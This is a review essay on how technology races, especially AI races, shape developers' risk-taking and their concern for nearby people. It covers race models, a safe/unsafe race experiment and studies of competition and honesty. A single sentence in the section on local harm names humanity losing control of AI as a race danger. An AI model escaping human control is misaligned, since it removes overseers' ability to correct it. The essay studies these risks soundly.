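# How competitive races affect developers' risk-taking and their moral concern for local harms

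## What a race is, and which harms are local

A technology race is a contest to build something first, and people who believe they are in one may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a company is about to fire a new rocket engine a few miles from a town. Warning the residents and giving them time to leave would take three weeks, but the engineers expect another company to fire a similar engine in two weeks. That expectation might make them more willing to fire the engine without warning. It might also make them care less about the residents. These two effects require different evidence, and a claim that races make developers reckless can mean either.

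### Races, ordinary competition and rivalry

In a race, all or most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first, which isn't true of most competition. Two bakeries on one street compete for the same customers, but the second to open still sells bread and can overtake the first by baking better. The psychologist Morton Deutsch defined competition in 1949 as a setting in which one participant's success comes at another's expense, which covers both races and the bakeries. In *The Psychology of Rivalry*, Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010) reserve the word rivalry for competition with a known opponent, where the history between the two makes winning matter more than the prize alone would. Races don't require rivalry, since a team can race against strangers, and old rivals can compete for decades without being in a race.

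Races differ in how much the winner takes. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a shared database that keeps each structure hidden until about the time of publication. They found 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either could see the other's. The losing paper drew 21% fewer citations than it would have drawn had it won, which left it with 44% of the pair's total, so this race is a mild one. The scientists they surveyed thought it was much harsher, expecting the loser to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, which would leave it with about 29% of the total.

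### Real, mistaken and asserted races

A race is real when at least two parties are trying to finish first and the first to finish gets most of the prize. A perceived race is a situation that the people in it believe to be a race, whether or not a rival is close or even competing. Either can exist without the other. Most of the losing teams in the protein races learned of their competitor only near the end, when the other team published. Yet structural biologists as a group overestimate the chance of losing out between submission and publication. They put it at 27%, while Hill and Stein found it to be about 3%.

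Such mistakes can have larger consequences. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, later blamed its lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Research on how people behave in a race should therefore study the race as they perceive it. A developer (the person, team or company that builds the technology) can react only to competitors it believes exist, and may well do so even when that belief is wrong.

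Sometimes people merely assert that there is a race because the claim is useful to them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) collects examples from American lobbying. In 2017, by the account it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Transformer also notes that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. However, a state can pursue a goal that it leaves out of its published plans, and the heads of several Chinese companies do say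 that they want to build AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race.

What is described as an AI race between countries can actually be a race between companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI competition has a finish line. They argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader's advance speeds up its followers. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. The main objection is that an AI system able to improve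 itself might turn a short lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would require exponential returns, while diminishing returns are the norm in technology. If they are right, AI competition between countries does not meet the definition of a race, no matter how many participants believe it is one.

Talk of a race can also start one, because each side takes the other's spending as proof that they are racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore treated the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race.

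### Local harm

Local harm is harm to identifiable people close to the work or the product, such as workers, neighbours, test subjects and early users. Private risk is a possible loss that the developer itself would bear. If a company tests a rocket engine that could explode, the possible loss of its test stand is a private risk, and any injuries to nearby residents would be local harm.

Developers can also harm their rivals. Kilduff and colleagues recall that British Airways admitted to a campaign against Virgin Atlantic in which it called Virgin's customers and falsely told them their flights had been cancelled. The harm to the stranded passengers is harder to classify than the harm to Virgin, but British Airways could at least identify them by name.

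Catastrophe for a whole society is at the other end of the scale. Rendall and colleagues see dangers of this size in an AI race between the United States and China: a rival could get ahead, a war could break out, or humanity could lose control of AI. People who worry about such disasters do not necessarily worry about harm to neighbours and test subjects. An engineer may accept injuries at the test site because they think losing the race would be a disaster for the world.

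Some cases are hard to classify. If a volunteer test pilot crashes because the company skipped an inspection, the crash is a local harm, because the company decides when the aircraft is ready. The pilot's consent affects how wrong the harm is, but it covers only the dangers the pilot knew about. An inventor who flies a home-made machine alone over an empty field, however, takes a private risk.

A local harm can occur far from the work that causes it. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton nuclear test in the Marshall Islands. According to the Nuclear Museum, the military commander and the scientific director ordered the test to go ahead despite an increased risk of fallout on inhabited islands. Fallout gravely sickened islanders, and the authorities evacuated 236 of them, along with 28 American military personnel, according to the National Security Archive's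 *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. These harms were local because the planners could have identified the islands on a map beforehand. The explosion also spread fallout around the world. If this thinner fallout made anyone ill in Europe or South America, that harm was not local, because nobody could have said in advance who would fall ill, or could prove afterwards who had.

Closeness is better measured by the number of steps between the company and the person harmed than by physical distance. A chatbot user on another continent deals with the product directly, and the company usually holds an account and a record of the conversation. If the chatbot gives a sick user dangerous medical advice, the harm is local wherever the user lives. If the user instead has the chatbot write letters that cheat a pensioner out of her savings, another person's choice stands between the company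 and the victim, and the company does not know who she is. This case is borderline, and a strict reading of the definition excludes her. A translator who loses work because thousands of firms have adopted chatbots is clearly outside the definition, although the loss is real.

### Risk-taking and moral concern

Risk-taking is the chance of loss or injury that a developer accepts. Moral concern is the weight that other people's injuries carry in the decision as a reason in their own right, apart from lawsuits and bad publicity. A simple inequality keeps the two apart. The rocket engineers will skip the warning if

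G > C + w × H

where G is what they expect to gain by skipping it (the extra chance of finishing first, multiplied by the prize), C is the private risk that skipping it adds, H is the expected harm to the residents and w is the weight they give to that harm.

If C = 1, H = 10 and w = 0.5, in any common unit, the right-hand side is 6. With no competitor near, G might be 2, and the engineers give the warning. If a competitor appears and G rises to 10, they skip it. Their concern for the residents, w, is still 0.5, but they would now give up more by warning them. If G instead stays at 2 and w falls to 0.3, the right-hand side drops to 4, and the engineers still give the warning, although they care less about the residents than before. If w falls to 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.5 and they skip it. Someone who sees only that the engine went off without a warning cannot tell whether G rose or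 w fell.

Experiments can separate risk-taking from concern for bystanders by leaving one of them out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a game where unsafe development was faster but raised the player's own chance of a setback. There was no bystander to hurt, so H was zero. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and concern for bystanders could not have played a part in that change. Concern can also shrink while the risk stays the same. For example, after a competitor appears, a drug company might keep the dose and safety checks of a trial unchanged, but its staff might stop telephoning the volunteers who fell ill.

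### Three routes from race to harm

A race can change payoffs, which raises G in the inequality even if nobody's values change. But a company with no competitors can also rush, because it is impatient or because other people bear much of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on AI developers into discounting (the preference for having benefits sooner), the hazard that a developer imposes on others, and the pressure from the contest itself.

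A race can also change what people notice. Engineers who spend their days asking when the engine will be ready may never ask who lives near the test stand. They then leave H out of their decisions, even though they would be alarmed if somebody brought it up. A reminder about the residents could test this explanation. It should bring the warning back if inattention was the cause, and should do little if the engineers had already considered the harm to residents and judged the prize larger.

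A race can also change what people think is justified, so that they see the harm but judge it acceptable given what is at stake. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made such a judgement when he ordered AI into a range of military systems, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not reliably do what people intend). Arbel and Tokson, who quote him, add that a race can be "a convenient alibi" for companies that already give safety a low priority. In that case, the companies use the race to justify a decision they have already made, so the justification did not cause the decision.

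Group loyalty and pressure from managers can affect developers in any of these ways. For example, a bonus for meeting a launch date changes an engineer's payoffs, and a weekly meeting only about the schedule changes what the engineer notices.

### What would show a race effect

Isolating the effect of a race requires comparing developers of the same kind, some with a rival and some without, who are alike in everything else that could lead to the same harm. Secrecy, ignorance and deadlines can all lead to it without a race. A team that must hide its work cannot warn the neighbours, even if nobody is competing with it. Engineers who sincerely think a test harmless may care a good deal about the people nearby, and a deadline can hurry a team that has no competitor. The Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, combined all three. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes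 a secret project whose laboratory director expected no community to receive a serious dose of radiation, and whose timetable depended on President Truman's coming negotiations with Stalin.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a second study of structural biology, comes closest to the right comparison. Most teams in the field want to publish first, but some federally funded groups are meant to fill gaps in the protein database and care less about priority. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80% of everyone else's. Hill and Stein used each protein's characteristics to predict how much attention its structure would attract, then compared the more and less promising structures within each kind of group. If promising proteins were simply harder to solve, the difference should be the same in both kinds of group. Relative to the federally funded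 groups, the ordinary teams finished their promising structures more than four months faster than their unpromising ones, and the quality was 0.4 standard deviations lower.

Groups with different missions may differ in other ways, so Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results, and randomly told them either that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing or that almost certainly none was. The 309 who answered said they would spend 17 months on the project without a competitor and 11 with one, about a third less. With a competitor, an index of the checks they would carry out before submitting fell by only 3.4%, though the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment, fell by 5% to 10%. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers, most of them in other fields, gave similar results.

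These answers are about imagined projects and come from the roughly one in ten people who replied. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) avoids that weakness by observing what people did in a laboratory game. Participants gathered data before guessing at a hidden fact, and those who competed to be first gathered less than those who did not. The AI game of Fernández Domingos and Han allows no such comparison, because every pair in it was racing. It can show only how players respond to their position within a race, not the effect of racing itself.

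Neither of the studies with a no-rival comparison covered harm to other people. A carelessly determined protein structure wastes later scientists' time and may delay the design of a drug, but it injures nobody in the laboratory or next door. The survey experiment also had no group of scientists who faced a fixed deadline without a competitor, so it cannot show how much of the haste a deadline alone would have caused. The distinction matters outside the laboratory too. Hill and Stein mention that some volunteers in AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial received half doses by mistake, probably because of extreme time pressure. Several companies were competing to produce the first vaccine, but people were also dying every day without one, so the pressure may not have come from competition alone.

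## Why a race rewards risk, and what players do when they fall behind

### When skipping a precaution pays

Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning. One of them could spend a few weeks on a precaution that protects the people living near its test site. The delay would cut its chance of winning by 0.10, so the precaution costs it 10 in expected prize money. Without the precaution, the expected harm to the neighbours is 30. Let k be the share of that harm that the company itself pays for, through compensation, fines and lost business. A company that cares only about money will skip the precaution whenever

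10 > 30k

which means whenever k is below one third. It skips the precaution if it expects to pay for a fifth of the harm, and takes it if it expects to pay for half.

In the inequality G > C + w × H, this company has G = 10, C = 30 × k and w = 0. If it also gives some weight to the neighbours' injuries for their own sake, it skips the precaution only when 10 > 30 × (k + w), so moral concern can make up for weak liability. With k at 0.2, a w of 0.14 is enough for the company to keep the precaution. A larger prize makes skipping more attractive. If the prize were 400, skipping the precaution would be worth 40, and a company with no moral concern would skip it even if it had to pay for all of the harm.

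The two companies together gain nothing from this haste, because one company's extra chance of winning comes out of the other's. Suppose k is 0.2 for both. Whatever its rival does, each company gains 10 by skipping the precaution and pays 6, so it comes out 4 ahead. But if both skip it, their chances are even again and each ends up with 44 instead of 50, while the neighbours of the two test sites bear 48 of uncompensated harm. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The example leaves out the possible benefit of the public getting the technology a few weeks sooner.

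The value of k depends on who gets hurt and on what the company owns. Local harm is in one respect easier to deter than diffuse harm, because identifiable neighbours can sue, while people who fall ill from thinly spread pollution often cannot show who caused it. But secrecy keeps victims from learning what happened to them, and a company with little money cannot pay a large claim however strict the law is.

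According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of a disaster that would strike every competitor does not affect each one's decision to race for AGI, since a competitor would suffer it whether it had won or lost. A company can therefore dread the disaster and race anyway. This holds only to the extent that the company's restraint would not make the disaster less likely. Local harm can still affect the decision, because a company that takes precautions spares its own neighbours even if its rival's neighbours get hurt.

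### Models of a race to build AI

In the example above, each company lost 10 by being cautious, whatever its rival did. In most races, the loss depends on how cautious the other competitors are, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the equilibrium that results when several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

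In their model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so cutting safety can easily decide the race.

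Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also spoils, with probability d, a win that the team would have had anyway, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of such a win. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

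s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information made the race more dangerous. For two bitter enemies again, but with μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If both know both capabilities, the risk is 42%. The stronger team then always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, so the danger comes from a leader with a rival close behind. A leader with a lead of 0.2, for example, takes very few precautions.

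The effects of information and extra teams on risk depend on the conditions of the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when a small advantage is very likely to decide the race. Competitors who know each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and take fewer risks. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams, which usually add risk, make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that gambled. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

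Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found a different effect of the number of competitors. In this model, competitors decide how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any competitor loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance. All competitors end up equally loose, because one that is stricter than another faces the same chance of catastrophe and a lower chance of winning. The danger is greatest with two competitors, because with more of them a slight loosening is less likely to change who wins. This holds only if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. By Polborn's formula, three competitors have the same incentive to loosen their restrictions as two if each values winning as much as it fears the catastrophe, and a stronger incentive if each values winning more.

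In Polborn's model, competitors drop all restrictions if a small advantage in strength almost guarantees victory, even when winning is worth very little to them compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the most recent of these models. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together spend more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is the opposite of Polborn's earlier result, and a difference in assumptions may explain it. In the earlier model, the only drawback of restrictions is a weaker technology, whereas in the newer one, safety uses up resources that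 could have gone to speed. Advice to merge AI companies or keep them apart therefore depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the winner. Even above that number, the firms keep racing. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

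Suppose, as a simplified example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe costs every firm 1,000, and that any firm's AGI has a 15% chance of causing one. The winner can then expect 85 − 150 = −65. A firm that stays out while others build AGI can expect −150, because it bears the same risk without a chance at the prize. If it joins as one of four equal competitors, it can expect about −129. Each firm therefore does better by joining if others will build AGI anyway, even though every firm would prefer that nobody built it.

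In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. A firm can also gain by committing to slower, safer work if its rivals believe the commitment, because they then slow down too. Rivals need to be able to check the commitment, since a promise the firm could quietly break would leave them with the same reason to hurry.

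Competition can even slow developers down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may deploy too early when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A drug company, for instance, might wait for a competitor to discover the side effects of a new kind of drug. Waiting makes sense only if coming second is still worthwhile, so it is less likely in a winner-take-all race.

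### An experimental AI race

All of these models describe players who calculate well and know the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people play. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Players also earned a small amount each round. They got 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

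The player who had taken the most steps at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

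Consider a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, against an opponent who always chooses Safe. A player who also stays Safe throughout will tie, and collects half the prize plus 1 for each round, or 59 in total. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and earns 100 + 8 + 2.4 = 110.4. One Unsafe round in nine makes the chance of a setback 10%, so the expected earnings are about 99. A second Unsafe round adds another 10 percentage points of risk without making the victory any more certain, and expected earnings fall to about 89. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following expected earnings:

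| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 2 | 109 | 97 | 89 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe round therefore has a very high expected payoff at every level of risk, provided the opponent stays Safe. If both players always choose Unsafe, they tie and each faces the maximum risk. When that risk is 90%, each can expect about 7, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

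Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their taste for risk made no significant difference.

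The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. It chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the 60% group or the 90% group (p = 0.049 for each comparison). But the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences in how often the groups chose Unsafe were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

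The researchers then explored how players' choices depended on the course of the race, using 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players tended to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had, and this was the clearest pattern. In the simpler analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move (coefficient 0.863, p < 0.001). In the fullest analysis, which let the effects of past moves and position depend on each other, the odds were about 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

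This pattern could arise even if players ignored their opponents, because two bold people paired by chance would both tend to play Unsafe. The preregistered version of the analysis gives each pair its own baseline, which should partly correct for this. In that version, the effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the effects of earlier moves as causal.

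The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were (coefficient −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). The estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level. Without a control for players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (−0.238, p = 0.113). The effect also depended on the player's own last move (interaction 0.466, p = 0.011). After an Unsafe move against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

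A real effect of falling behind might be hard to see in these data, because a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. The players in front were therefore disproportionately people who liked the Unsafe option anyway. A researcher could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

Even a clear effect would not prove that players feared losing. Losers faced no setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 per round at no risk. Staying behind on purpose could also be the best plan. For example, over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts with Safe and then copies an opponent who always chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6. Choosing Unsafe from the start against the same opponent would tie the race and earn about 7 on average.

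Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members copy strategies that earn more. Always choosing Safe was never stable, because a player who chose Unsafe once and then copied the opponent could beat it. At a maximum risk of 90%, the stable strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. The simulations matched the experiment's overall pattern, but they fitted it best when the simulated players chose strategies with a lot of randomness.

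Every pair was racing and the game had no bystanders, so the results can't show how the same people would have behaved alone or when someone else could be hurt. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of losing £2 might refuse a 10% chance of injuring a stranger, or might accept it more readily because the stranger would be the one injured.

### Trailing contestants in other experiments

Economists have studied risk-taking in tournaments for longer, and some of their experiments include people who were not competing. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) gave 280 Norwegian students 100 units of play money in each of nine rounds and let them bet any part of it. Each bet had a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake; otherwise, the stake was lost. 160 students were paid according to their own earnings. The other 120 competed in groups of three, and only the student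 with the most money in each group after nine rounds won a prize.

Competition increased students' risk-taking only when they received frequent news of how they were doing. When students placed a new bet and saw the result every round, competitors bet 60 on average and those not competing bet 49. When they placed bets and saw results only every three rounds, competitors bet 47 over the first six rounds and the others bet 57, a significant difference. Over all nine rounds, the gap was smaller and not significant.

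Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, found a similar result in a task that required real effort. Competitive pay reduced risk-taking when people knew nothing about their peers and increased it when they had information about them. If this carries over to technology, a developer who receives weekly reports on a rival may take more risks than one who knows only that a rival exists.

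Eriksen and Kvaløy also found that students who were behind took significantly more risk than the leaders, and more the further behind they were. This makes sense when only the winner is paid. A student who is 80 units behind before the last round and bets nothing will lose unless the leader makes a losing bet, and the student loses nothing more by betting everything. The leader has reason to avoid risk. Eriksen and Kvaløy cite mixed evidence from outside the laboratory. Some studies found that investment funds with a poor first half of the year took more risk in the second half, while others did not.

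A gamble helps a trailing contestant only if the leader cannot copy it successfully. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied pairs of players who each chose between a safe and a risky strategy. Risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' risky strategies tended to succeed together, and most players behaved roughly as the theory predicted. The second factor matters because the leader can take the same gamble. If two rival aircraft makers adopt the same untested engine, it will work for both or fail for both, and the trailing company will still be behind. That company has more to gain from an engine its rival is not using.

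In all these contests, a risky choice could improve a contestant's chance of winning. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes an experiment in which it could not. Each of 192 students started every round with 100 units and could bet on a lottery with a one in five chance of winning. Only the student with the most money at the end of the round received a prize. With four contestants, a student who bet less than the other three would win whenever all three lost their bets, which happens 51% of the time. The best strategy was therefore to bet nothing, whatever the others did.

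Most students bet anyway, and they bet more when the contest felt more competitive. The average bet was 18 with two contestants, 37 with four, and 51 when the four also learned how much money each round's winner had ended up with. A larger winning total in one round led the other contestants to bet more in the next. These totals were misleading, because a winner with a large total had usually made a large bet and been lucky, and the others couldn't see the contestants who had made the same bet and lost.

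This result matters for the payoff account of races because it shows that people may take a risk in a contest even when it lowers their chance of winning. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people associate success with boldness and follow that rule of thumb where it does not apply. However, students may have found the four-person game harder to work out, and even the least competitive version had an opponent. The bets also put nobody else at risk. Some experiments have found that people who lose a contest become less honest, but whether competitors become less honest is a question about moral restraint and needs separate evidence.

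### When the competitor behind is a state

Trailing contestants in a tournament can gamble freely because they have nothing left to lose, but a state that is behind in a race for a dangerous technology usually still has a great deal to lose. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race between two states for such a technology. Each gains technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version of the technology, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

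In this model, a state that is far behind does not take the risk, because it has little hope of winning even with the powerful but dangerous version of the technology. Nor does a state that could accept its rival's victory. Stafford and colleagues doubt, for example, that the United Kingdom would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think Russia might. The dangerous case is a hostile state that is behind but close enough to win by sacrificing safety. The risk of disaster falls if that state catches up, but rises if a moderately hostile state does, because the moderately hostile state was unwilling to use the dangerous version when it was further behind.

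The students in Norway bet more the further behind they were, whereas the states in this model give up when they are too far behind. The two groups differ because a losing student would have received no prize anyway, so a failed bet left them no worse off, but a state that causes a disaster suffers from it even if it had already lost the race.

A company that endangers its neighbours could be in either position. A large, profitable company that falls behind in one product still has its other business to protect. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless it wins can expect to pay little of any compensation it owes, so its k may be close to zero. In the two-company example, falling behind could then lead the start-up to skip the precaution even if the prize and the staff's concern for the neighbours had not changed. None of the experiments above tested this, since none had a third party whom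 a trailing player could harm.

Making a technology safer does not always reduce the danger either. Stafford and colleagues found that a modest safety improvement can lead a state to deploy a powerful version it would otherwise have considered too risky, which may raise the overall chance of disaster. Similarly, a better blast wall at a test site could lead engineers to try a larger engine. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements do reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when the states are more hostile, because they are already willing to use the dangerous version.

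The gap between competitors affects how much risk they take, so the leader can reduce the danger by helping the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons. In some cases the pact is self-enforcing, because both sides do better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far apart the competitors are.

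## Whether competition and rivalry weaken moral restraint

In the race models, developers cut safety because winning is worth more to them than caution, and their concern for other people stays the same. Competition might also weaken that concern, which would lower w, the weight that a developer gives to other people's injuries in the inequality G > C + w × H. Few researchers have measured w directly. Most have instead asked whether people lie, cheat or give less away when they compete.

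### Forty-five experiments on one question

Adam Smith expected markets to civilise people, while Karl Marx expected them to breed dishonesty. Experiments have not settled the question. In a well-known experiment by Falk and Szech, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later experiments with other designs raised doubts about how robust this result is and what it means.

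In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) gave many research teams the same question. Each team designed an online experiment in which one group competed and another did not. Huber and colleagues drew 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 people, all playing for real money, to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

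Twenty-three of the designs measured morality by cheating or deception, nine by donations to charity, nine by generosity to other players, and four by something else. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles for five minutes, reported their own scores and earned 10p for each answer they said was correct. Those in the competitive group earned another 70p if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent, so they could win by lying. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 competitors. They then decided how much of 50p to give to charity, which had no effect on who won the prize.

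Across all 45 designs, people who competed behaved slightly worse (d = −0.086, 95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.086 means a random person who did not compete would behave better than a random competitor about 52% of the time, instead of 50%. Dropouts may explain part of this effect. In four designs, participants left the competitive and non-competitive groups at noticeably different rates, and the estimate for the other 41 was −0.066.

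The results also varied between designs by more than chance can explain. The estimates had an average standard error of 0.108, which is roughly how far an estimate would miss the true effect because of who happened to take part. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about 1.6 times as large. Huber and colleagues assigned people to designs at random and analysed all the data in the same way, so this variation must come from the designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave better in about three designs out of ten.

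A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. According to Huber and colleagues, a researcher who picked one of these designs at random could expect a result from −0.477, a substantial harm, to 0.308, a moderate benefit. Even a huge number of participants would narrow the range only to between −0.415 and 0.246, because the differences between designs would remain. It is also unclear which features of the designs matter. The type of moral behaviour, whether winners received a cash prize and whether participants could win by misconduct together explained only 6.4% of the variation.

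In an experiment by Villeval and co-authors, people lied more when they competed, but only if their opponent could lie too. Similarly, a developer in a race might cut corners only if it thinks its competitor can do the same.

The participants in the 45 experiments were strangers who competed online, mostly for small sums, so the average effect could be larger or smaller among engineers who have spent years trying to beat another company. Those engineers have also chosen to compete. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, found that competition increased dishonesty among people randomly assigned to it, and that less honest people chose it more often when given the option. A company in a race might therefore behave worse than others partly because of the people it attracts.

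### Losing as a possible cause

Losing a competition may weaken moral restraint more than competing itself does. One of the 45 teams had pairs of people compete in a number-guessing game and then play a separate honesty game alone. Isler (2023) reports in *Does competition make us less moral?* that competition had a small overall effect (d = −0.1) that was not statistically significant. When the team analyzed winners and losers separately, only the losers had become less honest (d = −0.34), and their change was about four times the average effect across the 45 designs. This analysis was exploratory. Isler wrote in June 2023 that nobody had yet replicated it, and no direct replication appears to have followed.

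Related experiments have had different results. Necker found that losing the first of two competitive rounds led people to cheat more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less. Cheating could help those losers win the second round, whereas dishonesty in Isler's game could not undo the earlier defeat. A developer that is behind in an unfinished race is more like Necker's losers.

In *Does Competitive Winning Increase Subsequent Cheating?*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022) repeated an often-cited experiment in which winners had cheated more in a later dice game. This time, neither winning nor losing had a significant effect on cheating, the team wrote in The Conversation (*Does entitlement make you more likely to cheat?*).

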